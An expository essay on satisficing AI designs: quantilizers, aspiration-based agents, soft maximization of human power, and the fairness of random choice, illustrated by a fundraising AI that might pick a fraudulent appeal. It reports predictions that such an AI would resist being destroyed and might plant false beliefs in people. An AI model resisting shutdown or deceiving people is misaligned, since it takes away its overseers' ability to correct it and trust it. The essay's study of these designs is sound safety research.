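A fundraising AI that has to raise at least 40 can run the matched-gift campaign (C), press reluctant donors (D) or send the fraudulent appeal (E), and the threshold doesn't determine which. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011 that satisficers tend to become maximizers, but by 2015 he thought the real problem was that the threshold leaves this choice open. An AI with only a threshold has no defined behavior until someone adds a rule for choosing among the acceptable actions.

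Armstrong imagines an AI that needs an expected utility of only 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could press the button and stop. It could also turn itself into a maximizer, write a giant Harry Potter fan fiction, or send out another machine to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. All of these meet its standard. Designers who expect the AI to do the minimum have to define that minimum in its program.

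One reader asked why an AI would do more than its threshold requires if it gained no utility from the extra actions. Someone with a dull job does just enough to keep it because he would rather be at the pub. An AI whose rule only sets a threshold has no such competing preference, so it has no reason either to take the extra actions or to avoid them.

### Picking and choosing

In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people choose when they prefer one option to another, and pick when they are indifferent between them. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of seemingly identical candies. Someone who wants a candy and may take only one has to pick.

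Picking is easier than choosing, and Sunstein thinks it sometimes makes sense even for government officials. Ullmann-Margalit adds that picking isn't always trivial, because the reasons on each side can be equally strong even when a lot is at stake.

The candies are alike for everyone, but C, D and E are alike only in reaching 40. Suppose an official can afford either of two routes for a road, one through an empty field and the other through forty homes. If he picks one because both are within budget, he ignores most of the reasons relevant to the decision. Picking is acceptable when the options are alike for everyone they affect, or when the person picking has good reason to think they are, but the fact that they all meet a threshold isn't such a reason.

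In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from following a hunch and from holding a lottery, and concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. A computer can't pick without an instruction for breaking ties, even if that is only "take the first on the list". Its designers need a reason for that instruction, even though the AI may have no reason to prefer one plan over another.

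### Seven rules for three plans

To compare the possible instructions, suppose C takes 20 days of work, D takes 10 and E takes one. In the first month C brings one complaint, D brings two and E brings none, because its victims haven't noticed yet.

| Rule | What it selects | What the AI needs to know | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | E | Money raised | −9,900 |
| First found | Depends on the search order | Whether each plan reaches 40 | 37.5 if plans come up as often as people use them |
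| Least effort | E | Days of work | −9,900 |
| Fewest side effects | E | Complaints | −9,900 |
| Closest to normal practice | C | How often people use each plan | 40 |
| Random draw with equal chances | Each plan a third of the time | A list of acceptable plans | −3,270 |
| Asking a person | Depends on the person | The person's answer | At most 50 |

Taking the highest score makes the threshold pointless, since the AI does what a maximizer would do.

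An AI that takes the first good-enough action it finds is following Simon's stopping rule, which needs little information and adds no second quantity to optimize. The learning algorithm in *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) stops exploring as soon as it finds an action above its aspiration level. It tracks how far its rewards fall short of that level, which it can observe even though it doesn't know the best possible reward.

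Shinriki and colleagues analyze a related rule that favors options the agent has tried often, so the agent's choice among good-enough actions depends on its history. With an aspiration level of 30, an agent that has tried C 90 times, D nine times and E once stays with C, but one that has tried all three equally often chooses E. The rule therefore protects the donors only if the agent's habits were good to begin with.

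Minimizing effort can also be an extreme goal, although many people expect a satisficer to do it. An AI that minimizes effort has a reason to skip safety checks, and it could avoid nearly all the work by handing the job to a maximizer.

An AI that minimizes side effects would choose C if it could see the hidden costs. Complaints are only a proxy for those costs, and the AI now optimizes this second proxy instead of the first. A lower threshold for money makes this worse because more plans meet it. If a million plans reach 40, the one with the fewest complaints may well be one that prevents people from complaining.

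Choosing the plan closest to normal practice works well here, since C is the most common of the three. But the result depends on how the designers describe the plans. If they list 2,000 equally common versions of C and 1,000 of D, each version of C has a base probability of 0.000075 and each version of D about 0.00005. The fraudulent appeal, still listed as one plan with a probability of 0.0001, then counts as the most normal.

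Drawing at random in proportion to the base probabilities avoids this, because the probabilities of the versions of C still add up to 0.15. The 0.2-quantilizer uses this rule and selects fraud once in 2,000 campaigns. With equal chances, the AI commits fraud a third of the time. Whether it is fair to choose by lot is a separate question.

Asking a person can give the AI information it lacks. A fundraiser who understands plan E will reject it, but one who sees only the money column may approve it. If the AI also learns which descriptions win approval and words its plans accordingly, approval becomes another proxy to optimize.

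People also make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, model a person who wants one of two things done but gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. The machine can act on the first answer or ask for confirmation, starting again if the answers disagree. Each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 percent. After this discount, the person's chance of getting what they want is 0.891 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two, so the machine should ask for confirmation once.

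They also calculate how many options to offer. If someone can find the one they want 88 percent of the time on a list of two, the best length is about six, because people make too many mistakes with longer lists. Neither calculation helps if the person doesn't know about the hidden cost, because they will confirm the fraudulent appeal as readily as they ordered it.

### Aiming for a target

Jobst Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a research project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that gives AI agents targets to hit, called aspirations, instead of quantities to maximize. An AI managing the climate, for example, might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. SatisfIA contrasts this with satisficing, in which more of the objective is still better but the agent stops early. The warming target is different because neither more warming nor less is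 always better.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes how such an agent works. The agent has a model of its environment and keeps a running total of one or more quantities. Its task is to make the expected final total fall inside a target set, which can combine several quantities, as in an order for ten apples or oranges at no more than one euro each.

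The crudest way for an AI to hit a target on average is to choose randomly between maximizing and minimizing, with the odds set to give the right average. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* points out that an AI told to restore the pre-industrial climate could then randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The researchers instead have the AI look for less extreme actions and pass the target forward from one step to the next.

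Their example is a household robot that goes shopping for apples. It can walk to the market, take a bus that has a two in three chance of arriving before the market closes, or stay at home. At the market it buys one or two packs of three. Walking therefore yields between 3 and 6 apples, the bus yields between 2 and 4 on average, and staying at home yields none.

Suppose the target is an average of 2.5. The robot first gives each action its own target, the closest value to 2.5 that the action can achieve. That is 3 for walking, 2.5 for the bus and 0 for staying at home. It then picks one action whose target is no higher than 2.5 and one whose target is no lower, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average 2.5. If it picks walking and staying at home, it walks with probability 5/6, since 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. If it walks, its target at the market is 3, and it buys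 one pack.

If the robot considers the bus and staying at home, it always takes the bus. The bus target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot gets to the market in time, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. If it arrives too late, its new target is 0. The average target is still 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. At the market, the robot buys one pack with probability 0.75 and two packs with probability 0.25.

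| Method | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize or minimize | 58% | 0% | 42% | 2.5 |
| Take the bus | 33% | 50% | 17% | 2.5 |
| Walk or stay at home | 17% | 83% | 0% | 2.5 |

### The guarantee and its limits

If the AI's model is correct and some strategy can achieve the target, the method always achieves it in expectation. The proof works backward from the last step. At each choice, the method sets the action probabilities so that the actions' targets average to the current target. After each action, rescaling keeps the average over the possible outcomes the same. The method also works for a target range, as long as the whole range is achievable.

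The calculation is faster than searching through every strategy. An environment with 20 situations and five actions in each has 5^20, or about 95 trillion, ways to assign an action to each situation, but only 100 situation-action pairs. Dima and colleagues show that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, which are combinations of a situation, an action and the next situation. It grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of quantities to track.

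These results require a known environment with a finite number of situations, none of which can recur. The AI also has to find reference strategies whose results surround the target. With one quantity, these are the strategies that maximize and minimize it, so the AI works out how to maximize even though it aims for something else. With two quantities, it needs three strategies whose results form a triangle around the target. The researchers couldn't prove how long this search takes, but in their simulations the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities.

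The guarantee covers only the average. A household that shops every week can accept this, because buying too many apples one week makes up for buying too few in another. Mistakes with the climate can't average out this way, because there is only one climate. An aspiration by itself therefore has the same flaw as Armstrong's range, which allowed a coin toss between the fraudulent appeal and the standard letters.

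Designers can discourage an AI from endlessly adding precautions after it paints a car pink by asking for a success probability between 0.95 and 0.99, which gives it no reason to go beyond 0.99. But if painting the car succeeds with probability 0.999, the AI has to make itself less reliable to stay within that range, for instance by skipping the job almost one time in a hundred.

### Using the leftover freedom

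Usually only a few strategies maximize a quantity, but many can hit a moderate target. In the method of Dima and colleagues, the AI may consider any action, then mix in others that bring the average back to the target. It gives the first action as much probability as the target allows. Designers can use this freedom to choose among actions to favor safer ones.

One possible criterion favors actions that make the total less variable, which would lead the shopping robot to walk or stay at home. Another favors actions close to a default policy that the AI learned by watching people. A third, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the AI could make the world from a given situation if it malfunctioned or tried to. Keeping this low is meant to keep the AI out of situations where a failure would be disastrous.

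Simple criteria can backfire. In one example from the project, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest at most six a day. One criterion penalized the agent when its target was close to the limit of what it could still achieve. The agent harvested six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third, and none after that. Another criterion penalized large daily harvests. The agent did nothing for four days, then harvested two, six and six. Both criteria were meant to discourage extreme actions, but they took only the next step into account.

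Dima and colleagues therefore advise against letting the AI simply minimize any of these criteria. They suggest a softmin rule, which makes an action's probability proportional to e^(−β × penalty), where a larger β means stronger optimization. Suppose the fundraising AI uses this rule to choose among C, D and E, with β = 1 and the number of complaints as the penalty. It still chooses E, and so commits fraud, two times out of three, because E has the lowest penalty and there are only two alternatives.

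A penalty for departing from normal practice works much better. If the penalty is ln(1/p), where p is the plan's base probability, the softmin rule with β = 1 chooses each plan in proportion to p, so the AI behaves exactly like the 0.2-quantilizer. Adding the complaints to this penalty raises the chance of fraud from 0.05 percent to 0.16 percent and lowers the expected net value from 37.5 to about 25. The bad criterion still does harm, but the base distribution limits that harm.

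### From targets to human power

The project's first attempts used learning instead of planning. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, from an internship Heitzig supervised, adapted standard reinforcement learning to aim for a target. Results were promising in bandit problems but disappointing in more complex settings. By the time of the 2024 paper, preliminary experiments suggested that learning could work when there was only one quantity.

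Heitzig has since worked on a design that does give the AI a quantity to increase. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an AI should increase people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, without having to know which goals they have. They call this ability power and measure it in bits. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit, and one who can choose among four has two. A person who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes between them, has zero bits, because the measure rewards reliability. The total for a group gives most weight to the people with the least power.

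The AI maximizes this total softly. In the 2026 version, it is 2^β times as likely to choose an action that gives people one more bit of long-term power, so twice as likely if β = 1 and 32 times as likely if β = 5. Heitzig and Potham keep β limited because their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power. Even soft maximization is a reversal for Heitzig, whose earlier project was based on the premise that a powerful AI should not maximize any measure of the state of the world.

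Softness alone offers little protection against a large error. Suppose the measure overrates one harmful action by 10 bits, and the AI has 100 other actions that are about equally good. With β = 1, the harmful action is 1,024 times as likely as each of the others, so the AI takes it 91 percent of the time. A quantilizer would limit that probability to a fixed multiple of how often people take the action, but this formula has no base distribution from which to set such a limit.

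Heitzig and Potham predict that their AI would ask for confirmation, make binding commitments and usually let people pause it. It would probably stop them from destroying it, since they would permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. These predictions come from small mathematical models and informal reasoning, and the researchers plan to test the approach in a companion paper. They also mention using human power as a constraint, for example by requiring that it never fall below its starting level. Such a constraint would be closer to an aspiration, but sometimes no action would satisfy it.

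## Can it be right for an AI to choose at random?

A quantilizer draws at random so that it isn't certain to take a harmful action its designers failed to foresee. Philosophers who defend lotteries usually argue instead that a draw is fair to people with equal claims. Guarding against unforeseen harms is a good reason to choose at random, but neither it nor fairness excuses leaving a known fraud among the options.

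### What the draw protects against

Programmers already use randomness in this way. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives the example of Quicksort, a method for putting a list in order. Quicksort picks an item, divides the rest into smaller and larger items, and does the same to each part. A version that always picks the first item needs about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 items that are already in order. If the program shuffles the list first, it needs about 11,000 on average, whatever order the items came in. An unlucky shuffle can still make the sorting slow, but nobody can prepare a list that reliably does so.

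Similarly, as *Embedded Agency* points out, designers can trust a class of actions without trusting any single action in it. But this works only if the harms are in place before the random draw. When an opponent with a budget of 1.5 has to place the hidden costs in advance, the 0.2-quantilizer guarantees the charity 37.5, while always choosing plan C, the matched-gift campaign, guarantees 30. If the opponent can wait to see which plan is drawn, it can give C a hidden cost of 10, D (pressing reluctant donors) a cost of 30, or E (the fraudulent appeal) a cost of 15,000. Each cost comes to 7.5 when weighted by the chance of its plan being drawn, so the quantilizer now guarantees only 45 − (3 × 7.5) = 22.5, while always choosing C still guarantees 30. One such opponent would be a swindler who waits to see which campaign the charity launches, then sends out imitation letters.

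The guarantee also holds only on average. *Online Fair Division with Additional Information* (2025), which studies how to divide goods that arrive one at a time, uses a stricter test that requires every possible result of the draw to be fair. Randomizing can pass that test only if some fixed rule already does, because each possible result amounts to following a fixed rule. A charity that wants to be sure it never commits fraud therefore gains nothing from a draw that includes fraud, however small its chance.

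### Lotteries between people

Lawlor's *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* discusses a case that the philosopher John Taurek published in 1977. David needs the whole dose of a drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each. Taurek was inclined to toss a coin, which gives all six the same chance. The toss saves three people on average, whereas giving the drug to the five would save five, so whoever tosses the coin accepts a worse expected result in order to treat people equally.

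Ten years earlier, the economist Peter Diamond had argued that a random draw can be better than any of its possible results. If two people have an equal need for something that can't be divided, giving it to one is as good as giving it to the other. A coin toss between them then has the same expected value as either choice. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both a chance.

John Broome argued in 1990 that fairness can justify choosing at random. In his account, a person has a claim to a good if fairness is a reason for them to get it. When there isn't enough for everyone, the next best way to honor a claim is to give the person a chance of getting the good. Broome thought stronger claims should get better chances, but every claim should get some chance. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) describes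 two patients who need the same kidney, one with a 51 percent chance of surviving the transplant and the other with 49 percent. An algorithm that always picks the patient more likely to survive gives the other no chance of getting the kidney because of a two-point difference.

Fundraising plans, by contrast, have no claim to be chosen, so the AI does no injustice to the matched-gift campaign by choosing something else. A quantilizer can also be unfair when its options do involve claims. Suppose an AI had to give a kidney to one of two patients with equal claims and equal scores, and took its base distribution from doctors who had favored patients like the first nine times out of ten. It would then pick the first patient nine times out of ten. Giving the patients equal chances would be fair, but giving plans C, D and E equal chances would result in fraud one time in three.

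Fairness in Broome's sense also doesn't limit harm. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as holding that it is perfectly fair to give candidates with equal claims the same amount, even if that is nothing. An AI that cheated every donor out of the same sum would be fair to them in this comparative sense.

The two arguments are most alike when a lottery is used to keep bad reasons out of a decision, a purpose that has little to do with claims. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, reviews the idea that a draw "sanitizes" a decision in this way. An official who tosses a coin, for example, can't favor a friend. A quantilizer's draw similarly limits the influence of the proxy objective. Once a plan has passed the cutoff, a higher score can't improve its chances, which matters because a very high score may be high for a bad reason. Even a biased coin can sanitize a decision if nobody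 knows which way it is biased, and the quantilizer, too, needs only a draw that is unconnected to the hidden harms. But sanitizing supports a draw only among options that are all acceptable as far as anyone can tell.

### Should the fraud stay in the draw?

With q = 0.2, the fundraising AI sends the fraudulent appeal about once in 2,000 campaigns. The philosopher Brad Hooker raised a similar objection to Broome. Suppose one patient will die without a medicine and another will lose a finger. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims will occasionally save the finger instead of the life, which Hooker thinks would be very unfair. In response, Jain and colleagues suggest a partial lottery that settles the clearest cases first and draws only among the rest.

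The same answer applies to the AI. Its operator can't call fraud an unforeseen harm, since everyone knows that fundraisers sometimes commit it and mustn't. If the operator can remove plan E and doesn't, the low odds of the AI choosing it are no excuse. Removing it also lets the designers optimize more. The average hidden cost of ordinary behavior falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so they can lower q from 0.2 to about 0.067 and still keep the expected hidden cost within the old limit of 7.5. The AI would then choose D three quarters of the time and C the rest, and its expected net value would rise from 37.5 to 47.5.

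Fairness wouldn't justify keeping the fraud either. Broome distinguished claims, which people weigh against each other, from rights, which directly determine what someone ought to do. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal trials from their proposal for a similar reason: a court has to judge each defendant separately rather than against the others. A donor's right not to be cheated also doesn't compete with anyone else's, so there is nothing for a lottery to share out.

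The random draw is still useful after the designers have removed everything they know to be wrong. The AI sees only the money column, so somebody has to teach it to recognize fraud, and any test for fraud will miss some cases. If a filter catches 99 out of 100 fraudulent appeals, the quantilizer sends a fraudulent one about once in 200,000 campaigns. A maximizer with the same filter would look for the most lucrative plan that gets through, and if that plan was fraudulent, would choose it every time.

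Plan D, which presses reluctant donors, is harder to judge. It does more good than harm, but people disagree about when persuasion becomes wrong. If a designer removed every plan that anyone might object to, only standard letters would be left. Giving D a 25 percent chance in a random draw doesn't settle where to stop removing plans or whether D is wrong.

### What can the operator say to the person harmed?

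If the filter fails and a donor loses her savings to the fraudulent appeal, the operator can tell her that the policy was good on average. She may reply that the average is no use to her. Spiekermann thinks people who lose a gamble are owed a reason they can accept, and that equal odds beforehand aren't enough unless those people could also easily have won.

His example is a hypothetical choice between two vaccines for a million children who would otherwise all die. The first saves every child but paralyzes one of each child's legs. The second leaves each child with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from a random complication and otherwise does no harm, so about 1,000 children will die. Contractualists judge a policy by the strongest complaint any individual has against it. Some look at each child's prospects beforehand and allow the second vaccine, while others look at what happens to the victims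 and reject it.

In another version of the case, the complication is genetic rather than random. A thousand children have genes that make the vaccine fatal to them, and there is no time to find out which children they are. The odds look the same to everyone involved, and the philosopher Johann Frick sees no important difference between the two versions. Spiekermann does, because the doomed children never had a chance of surviving the vaccine. If such a treatment left its victims alive but in pain, nobody could truthfully tell them that they could easily have been spared.

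An AI that always chose the same plan would put anyone with a hidden vulnerability to that plan in the position of the doomed children. With a random draw, the AI could at least easily have done something else. But this doesn't help the cheated donor much, because the vaccine gamble was in every child's interest, while the quantilizer's gamble may not have been in hers. Her risk of fraud was 1 in 10,000 with a typical fundraiser, and the quantilizer raised it to 1 in 2,000, mostly for the benefit of the people the charity helps. Even a contractualist who looks only at people's prospects beforehand could object on her behalf, unless the donor cares enough about the charity's work to find the extra risk worthwhile.

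Defending the policy also differs from defending the act because the operator can learn something between the two. A doctor learns nothing between deciding to vaccinate a child and giving the injection. After the AI draws plan E, however, somebody could read the letter before it goes out. The policy was reasonable given what the operator knew before the draw, but that doesn't justify sending a letter that anyone could see was fraudulent after a quick review.

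The reviewer can safely reject a fraudulent plan and have the AI draw again, since this only removes a known wrong. But rejecting a plan because it doesn't raise enough adds optimization pressure. A reviewer who kept asking for another draw until the AI produced the plan that raised 100 would end up with the same plan a maximizer would have chosen.

The people who set up a random draw are still responsible for its outcome. If a manager rolls a die to decide whether to check a bus's brakes, and the unchecked brakes fail, the manager is to blame for the crash. Likewise, the people who chose the AI's objective, base distribution and q are responsible for what it does. Although the AI can treat two identical donors differently, Creel and Hellman (2022) point out in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an algorithm with a random step is still reproducible at a higher level of description, because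 it applies the same odds to the same input every time. They add that a decision by lottery isn't necessarily a decision for no reason, since there may be a good reason for holding the lottery.

Such a reason may not satisfy people. In *Rituals of Reason* (2022), participants voted on how to allocate a reward that only half of them could receive, and they were averse to both lotteries and obviously arbitrary procedures. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), a study of 4,250 people, found that giving reasons made public authorities' decisions seem fairer. Neither experiment can show whether a lottery is fair, but an operator whose only explanation is that a computer drew the result should expect people to be angry.

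### One arbitrary rule applied everywhere

Employers and lenders increasingly let algorithms choose between people, and the case for randomness is stronger here. Creel and Hellman begin with a hiring manager who interviews only people in purple shoelaces. They argue that this is silly but doesn't wrong the applicants. They understand an arbitrary rule as one that serves the employer's own aims badly, and employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue those aims well. The manager would wrong applicants by breaking a promise to use other criteria, or by using the shoelaces to keep out a particular race.

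The situation changes when everyone uses the same rule. By 2021, more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies were using the same vendor's software to screen applicants, and Jain and colleagues report a 2023 figure of over 60 percent. Such software can learn accidental patterns in its training data. One system meant to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans had learned to spot the word "PORTABLE", which the ambulance's scanner printed on its images. If hiring software rejects someone because of a similar accident, that person may be unable to get an interview anywhere. Creel and Hellman think this is a serious wrong, because it shuts a person out of an important part of life without a good enough justification.

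Their remedy is to train several models that are about equally accurate and pick one at random for each decision. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model identifies all of them except Juan, and another identifies all of them except Alice. If ten employers use the first model, Juan gets ten rejections. If each employer tosses a coin to choose between the two models, the chance that all ten reject Juan is 1 in 1,024. The employers still make ten mistakes in total, but these are split between Juan and Alice, about five each.

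In hiring, spreading mistakes across applicants helps because one rejection does a person little damage and ten do a lot. But ten frauds against ten donors aren't clearly better than ten against one, since every victim suffers the whole harm. Randomizing in hiring is meant to change who bears the mistakes, while a quantilizer randomizes to limit how likely the worst ones are. With many copies of the AI, independent draws spread the frauds out but don't reduce their expected number.

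Jain and colleagues add an argument from uncertainty. They tested it on Swiss data from 2003, using models that predicted who would stay unemployed for at least a year, and assumed there were enough training places for a quarter of the people. When the places went to those with the highest predictions, about 63 percent of them did stay unemployed that long. Giving only half the places to those with the highest predictions, and the other half by lottery to people close to the cutoff, reduced this figure by only 0.8 percent. Another method trained eleven versions of a model on different samples of the data, gave places to everyone all eleven selected, and held a weighted lottery for the remaining places. For one type of model, this lowered the figure only from 64.3 to 64.1 percent.

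In simulations where several institutions made such decisions, giving up about 2 percent of the expected benefit reduced the number of people whom every institution rejected by more than 20 percent. Jain and colleagues suggest that even this small loss may not be real, because a decision-maker who maximizes expected benefit using uncertain predictions is treating noise as knowledge. The reasoning behind quantilization is similar. But the worst result of an unlucky draw in the Swiss data was a training place for someone who would have found work anyway. Because the data contain nothing like plan E, they show that randomizing loses little expected benefit when the options are similar, but they don't show whether it is safe when one option is terrible.

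Later work both defends and criticizes lotteries. Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, argues that fixed cutoffs are sometimes unfair and that a lottery would be fairer. She answers the objection that lotteries should only break exact ties by pointing to criteria that are both arbitrary and widely standardized, the combination that worried Creel and Hellman. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Fairness Interventions Are Arbitrary*, examined popular methods that use randomness to reduce bias, and found that members of some groups can face a higher risk of an arbitrary decision than others. These methods can therefore be unfair in how they distribute that risk.

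Several research funders, including the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, draw at random among all proposals above a quality threshold. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that this can fund a weak proposal and reject one that is clearly better. A quantilizer can make the same mistake if it draws among plans when the designers know that one is better than another in every way, including harms. The designers should then remove the worse plan, but they are quantilizing because they rarely have such knowledge.

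*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) criticizes lotteries that accept the top tier, reject the bottom tier and draw among the middle. A tiny change in a reviewer's score can move a candidate across a boundary, which brings back the arbitrariness that the lottery was supposed to remove. The paper proposes making each candidate's chance rise gradually with the score. A quantilizer's cutoff is just as abrupt. If the estimate for plan B, the calls to past donors, rose from 39.99 to 40.01, its chance would jump from zero to 75 percent and plan C's would fall from 75 percent to zero. This would be a reasonable complaint for a research applicant just below the line, but a fundraising plan can't be wronged. Smoothing would cost the charity some money, so it would be worthwhile only if people stood to gain or lose by which plan came first.

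### Does a recorded seed make the AI accountable?

Computers usually calculate "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If the operator records the seed, the list of plans, their scores and the base distribution, an investigator can repeat the draw and check that the AI followed its rule. That would rule out the possibility that an employee picked the fraud and blamed the computer.

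The record doesn't prove that the operator used the first seed that came up. An operator who tried 2,000 seeds would have about a 63 percent chance of finding one that selected the fraud, and could then record only that seed. Committing to a seed in advance prevents this, but if outsiders can read the seed, they can predict what the AI will do and plan around it, like the opponent who waits for the draw. The operator could instead give the seed in advance to someone independent, who reveals it only after the AI has acted.

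If the programmers set the seed to 42 and never change it, the AI makes the same choice whenever it faces the same list. Instead of having a 1 in 2,000 chance of committing fraud, it either always commits fraud or never does. The reason Spiekermann gives losers then fails too. He objects to settling a dispute between two fifty-year-olds by looking up their numbers from a university lottery decades earlier, partly because the result was already on file. With a permanent seed, the cheated donor had likewise lost before the campaign began. Taking a new seed from an unpredictable source shortly before each draw avoids this problem, and the operator can still record it.

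Even a perfect record explains only why the AI chose the fraud over the other plans in the draw. The donor wants to know why the fraud was in the draw at all. To answer her, the operator needs other records of what the designers removed and why, how they chose q, how often a reviewer asked for another draw, and who read the letter before it went out.

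## Can ordinary human behavior set the limit on what an AI may do?

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. The fundraising AI has so far taken its base distribution from the typical fundraiser, who sends the fraudulent appeal (plan E) once in 10,000 campaigns. That figure describes what people do, which isn't always what they ought to do. Designers also have to estimate it from examples that may not cover the situations the AI will face. Ordinary behavior is useful evidence about which acts are safe, but it can't set the limit on what an AI may do by itself.

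### Typical conduct and reasonable conduct

Courts also use an imaginary ordinary person to judge real ones. Under negligence law, people are liable for harm if they took less care than a reasonable person would have in the same circumstances. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), Menlove had built a haystack near the land of his neighbor, Vaughan. Hay gives off heat as it decomposes. Menlove heard several warnings over five weeks that the stack was dangerous, but he said he would chance it. The stack caught fire and burned down two of Vaughan's cottages.

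Menlove's lawyers argued that he had followed his own best judgment and shouldn't suffer for lacking the highest intelligence. The judges replied that liability would then be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual" (quoted in Abbott, 2018, *The Reasonable Computer*). They held Menlove to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

"Ordinary prudence" could mean the care most people take or the care they should take. An American court separated the two in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. With working radios, the crews would have heard a forecast of worse weather and could have taken shelter. The only radios aboard were broken private sets. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios.

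Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable. In his opinion, excerpted in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, he accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. The case didn't depend on this remark, because only some tug owners had radios and there was no settled custom.

A quantilizer would copy an industry's careless habits and could make them worse. Suppose one tug owner in ten fits a radio, and an AI ranks voyage plans only by cost. Plans without a radio are cheaper, so they fill the top fifth of the ranking, and a 0.2-quantilizer never includes a radio. This is consistent with Taylor's bound, because the share of voyages without a radio rises only from 90 percent to 100 percent. The bound offers little protection if people ordinarily cause a lot of harm.

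Designers could instead start from reasonable conduct. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) recommends the legal standard as a guide to the behavior that developers should aim for and test in their models. The standard would help designers decide what to remove from a base distribution, and fraud would be an easy case. A jury usually decides what was reasonable after the event. As Lawfare explains, legislators can settle the matter in advance for well-defined situations such as traffic, and some situations call for the utmost care or only for slight care. But the standard doesn't supply the probabilities that a quantilizer needs, so a designer couldn't use it to decide whether plan D, pressing reluctant donors, should have a base probability of 5 percent or 20 percent.

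### Does reasonable care allow less than the best?

Hand proposed a formula for reasonable care in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A tug's crew accidentally set a barge full of flour adrift while trying to move it, and it sank. The employee who was supposed to watch the barge had gone ashore. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard, Hand considered the probability P of an accident, the size L of the loss, and the burden B of preventing it. According to Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, liability depends on whether B is less than P × L.

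Suppose a day watchman costs 20 and cuts the expected loss from 100 to 50, while adding a night watchman costs another 20 and cuts it to 35. The formula requires the day watchman, who costs less than the 50 he saves, but not the night watchman, who costs more than the 15 he saves. The owner's costs and the expected losses then total 70, compared with 100 if nobody watches the barge and 75 if both men do. An owner who follows the formula therefore chooses the set of precautions that minimizes the total cost to everyone, as a maximizer would, even though he doesn't take every possible precaution.

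Scheffler's agent-centred prerogative has nearly the same form, with M as the weight on a person's own losses. Hand's formula sets M = 1. If M = 3, the owner may do without the day watchman, because others' expected loss of 50 is less than the owner's weighted loss of 3 × 20 = 60.

A moral permission to do less therefore resembles reasonable conduct more than typical conduct. It is a norm, so people don't gain or lose it when their neighbors' habits change. But it is more lenient than Hand's formula, and it depends on the individual. Scheffler considers how much a particular person would have to sacrifice, and Chappell considers how much willpower the act would take. The judges in Menlove's case, by contrast, refused to make allowances for his abilities. The law leaves people free to do less than the best mainly by limiting what it covers. A man who buys new shoes instead of saving a distant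 stranger breaches no duty of care, so no court would apply the formula to him.

The formula wouldn't work as the AI's own objective, because nobody can give it P and L for unforeseen harms. But the charity can apply it to known risks. The 0.2-quantilizer sends the fraudulent appeal once in 2,000 campaigns, and the hidden cost is 10,000, so the expected cost of fraud is 5 per campaign. If having someone read each letter costs 2 and would catch any fraud, the charity is negligent to skip the review. With a typical fundraiser the expected cost is only 1, so the formula wouldn't require the same review.

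### Why an imitator can't rule out what people never do

Designers train a model to imitate records of what people did, and those records don't cover every situation. Carey assumes that designers may leave things out of the objective as long as the demonstrations make up for it, but nobody can demonstrate how to act in a situation that has never come up. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that even an ideal imitator can fail to restrain a reward-seeking agent in such situations. They study agents that must keep their KL divergence from the imitator low, which is roughly how developers train language models.

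Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on the direction of measurement. Suppose a fundraiser never commits fraud, and a model trained on her work gives fraud a probability of 1 in 1,000 per campaign. Her divergence from the model is about 0.001, so the model is excellent by the usual measure of training. An AI that behaves exactly like the model has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the fundraiser, because it sometimes does something she never does. Quantilizing has the same weakness. A 0.2-quantilizer can make an action up to five times as likely as it is under the model, so it can commit fraud once in 200 campaigns, even though five times the fundraiser's own rate is still zero.

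The model has too little information about her to lower the probability to zero. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal predictor that compares every pattern a computer program could generate. It first gives more weight to patterns with shorter programs, halving the weight for each extra bit, and then shifts weight toward the programs that best predict people's behavior.

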